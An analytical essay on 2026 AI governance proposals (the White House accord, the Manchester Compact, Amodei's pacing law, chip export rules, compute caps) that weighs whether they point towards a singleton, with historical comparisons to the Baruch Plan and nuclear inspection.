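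Bostrom describes how rules could spread without a government to impose them. The followers of a code agree to favour others who follow it. Once enough have joined, and they can check who complies, outsiders do better by joining. A group of countries that sold advanced chips only to those that accepted its AI inspections would work like this. The group would become a singleton only if its rules were broad enough to direct how the world as a whole behaved, and an agreement limited to AI might be far too narrow.

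### What could somebody newly do?

Political news is easier to weigh if we ask what power it creates. The signals in this table run from weak to strong.

| Signal | What somebody could newly do | What a singleton would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Criticise a company or government for breaking its word | Any means of compelling it |
| National licensing | Refuse a company permission to sell, export or train | Authority over other countries |
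| Power to halt training | Stop a particular system before it exists | The same, and knowledge of secret projects |
| State ownership of a leading project | Decide what the leading AI does | A lead large enough to control rivals |
| An international body that inspects and enforces | Find and stop a project in any member country | Power over non-members and over armies |

A singleton could arise from a state that owned the leading AI project and gained a decisive strategic advantage, or from an international body given its authority by consent. The international body would need more than the power to inspect AI projects and close data centres. It would also need broader powers, such as the ability to stop an invasion.

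### Most of 2026's announcements were promises

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter gave nobody the power to slow AI development, so as a step towards central control it ranks below even shared principles. But governments would need such tools before they could enforce a treaty.

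Two months later the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The auditor reports to the board committee, so each company still decides what to do about a problem. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its mention of future laws as vague. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*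 (The Straits Times, 2026). That board would move up the scale if it could give companies orders.

The British plan is more international but no more binding so far. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four aims:

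- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The third could become a strong signal, because a right to check developers in every G20 country would amount to international inspection. For now, Britain is only offering its AI Security Institute's help to companies and governments that want it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so the compact isn't yet backed by any domestic power either. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure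 from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

The newest proposal comes from the labs. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each lab adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Labs rarely share such data, so this is a small step towards letting rivals check one another. However, Kaplan warns that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a lab could stay under the limit and still make its models much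 more capable.

### Who could stop a training run?

The strongest proposal of the year came from a company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to bring this about. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most capable models. Amodei still rejects a general pause.

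Under this plan, government agencies or testers they license would test the most capable models, and the government could block training runs as well as releases. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger. If Congress passed the plan, the United States would reach the third row of the table. The Democrats will control both houses from January and are preparing AI legislation, but a bill would normally need the signature of the president, who prefers that the companies police themselves.

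David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The communication scholar Dave Karpf had already pointed out that Amodei wanted to regulate a race that his own company was winning, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

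Sacks's objection depends on how much the law covers. A law that applied only to the largest training runs would cost small developers little. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, and extending the law to those would impose the costs Sacks describes. More complete safety rules are therefore more likely to push out small suppliers, which would make Drexler's future of many independent services less likely, whoever is right about the motives.

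Only one of the year's main measures already has legal force. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had used overseas data centres to rent Nvidia chips they could not import. American officials can now refuse a licence for such chips even when the data centre is in a third country. The rule lets one government deny computing power to a rival, but gives it no control over how the rival uses the chips it already has.

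None of these measures would put a leading lab into state ownership or create an international body with powers of its own. The closest thing to an arrangement between the US and China, the two most important governments, is a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to set it up, but each side would choose what to report.

### Would controls leave one leader or several?

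Chip controls could widen one country's lead. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. A follower's lag grows until its next release, so going from six months between releases to twelve would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the leader as before.

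That would benefit several competing American companies. It would bring a singleton closer mainly if one of them pulled far ahead of the others or the government took control of them all.

Pacing only in the United States would shrink its lead over China. If American labs stopped for six months while Chinese labs carried on at the same speed, the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI measured would fall to one month. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

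This would soften the effect, but probably not for long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead allows, and so would probably require an international deal. If that is right, serious pacing would push governments towards the last row of the table. Several labs could then stay in business under a single authority that decided how far each could advance, which would combine a plural market with the beginnings of a singleton.

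Pacing doesn't automatically keep labs level, either. Suppose again that the leader is nine points and three months ahead, and that both labs gain three points a month. The table shows the gap once both labs have resumed progress.

| Rule | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| No pacing | 9 | 3 |
| Both labs slow to half speed on the same day | 9 | 6 |
| Each lab waits six months at a threshold for its own clearance | 9 | 3 |
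| Both labs wait at the threshold and restart together | 0 | 0 |

A limit on research computing would resemble the second row. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors check the figures, and that labs then move chips from improving AI to serving customers and safety research. In its example, a lab cuts the share it spends on improving AI from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. Under such a cap, a lab with twice as many chips would still have twice as much computing power for research. The gap in months would also double without anyone pulling ahead, so an analyst who tracked only that gap would raise a false alarm.

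Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing, according to Parekh. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed shared limits, each of which a lab could cross only after proving its safeguards. If each lab can go ahead when its own safeguards are ready, the leader regains its three-month lead. The followers catch up only if the leader has to wait for them, or if it publishes its safety methods so that they can pass each threshold more quickly. The claim that pacing preserves a plural world therefore depends on what pacing would mean in practice, which Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks nobody has settled.

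### What became of earlier plans

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous technology under common control. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. It could send inspectors anywhere, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

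The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. National control came much faster. Congress passed a law in the summer of 1946 that gave a federal commission ownership of the country's bomb material, and the commission took over on 1 January 1947.

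| Plan | Power it promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | A ban on using chemical and biological weapons, without inspectors | Inspectors for chemical weapons in 1997 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Ownership, inspection and punishment without a veto | No authority |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Inspection with the host country's consent | Much wider inspections after a 1970 treaty, but the great powers kept their bombs and vetoes |
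| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A ban on possession, without inspectors | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme |

The announcement itself didn't create an authority that could overrule a great power in any of these four well-known cases, though they can't give us a failure rate. Two inspectorates did emerge, but one reached its full role 72 years after the first ban and the other 24 years after Baruch's speech. AI may be harder to control than uranium because people can copy a model in minutes. But large training runs still need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could find.

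The veto is the most useful part of the comparison with nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can report a violation, but any permanent member of the Security Council can block punishment. An AI agency with the same weakness could improve safety without being anything like a singleton. The United States and China would break with this precedent if they agreed to let an agency stop their own projects without their consent.

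### Cheap statements and late powers

Comparing Anthropic's conduct with its CEO's proposals gives some idea of how much to discount such statements. Amodei wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and says it may lengthen the wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps slow Anthropic's own work, so they are better evidence of its intentions than Amodei's essay, but the company can reverse them at any time.

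The following probabilities are invented. They apply to an observer who initially gives a 10% chance to a singleton formed by states or agreements, and then sees one of these events within ten years.

| Event | Probability if such a singleton is coming | Probability otherwise | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The G20 endorses human control of AI | 0.95 | 0.85 | 11% |
| The United States gains the power to halt training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 18% |
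| The United States and China accept an inspectorate they cannot veto | 0.50 | 0.01 | 85% |

The third event would be nearly decisive evidence of a singleton future, but by then the singleton might be half built. The second would come earlier but be weaker evidence, because a country could want that power for ordinary safety reasons and never share it.

A budget for inspectors, a legal right to enter data centres, and a register of where chips are would all be signs of progress from a promise to a working authority. They are harder to fake than a communiqué, and inspectors would also improve other indicators. For example, Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which nobody could have worked out from public benchmarks.

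A legal power can also go unused for years. When an agency first orders a large company to stop a training run it wants to finish, and the company obeys, that will be better evidence of central control than the law that authorised the order.
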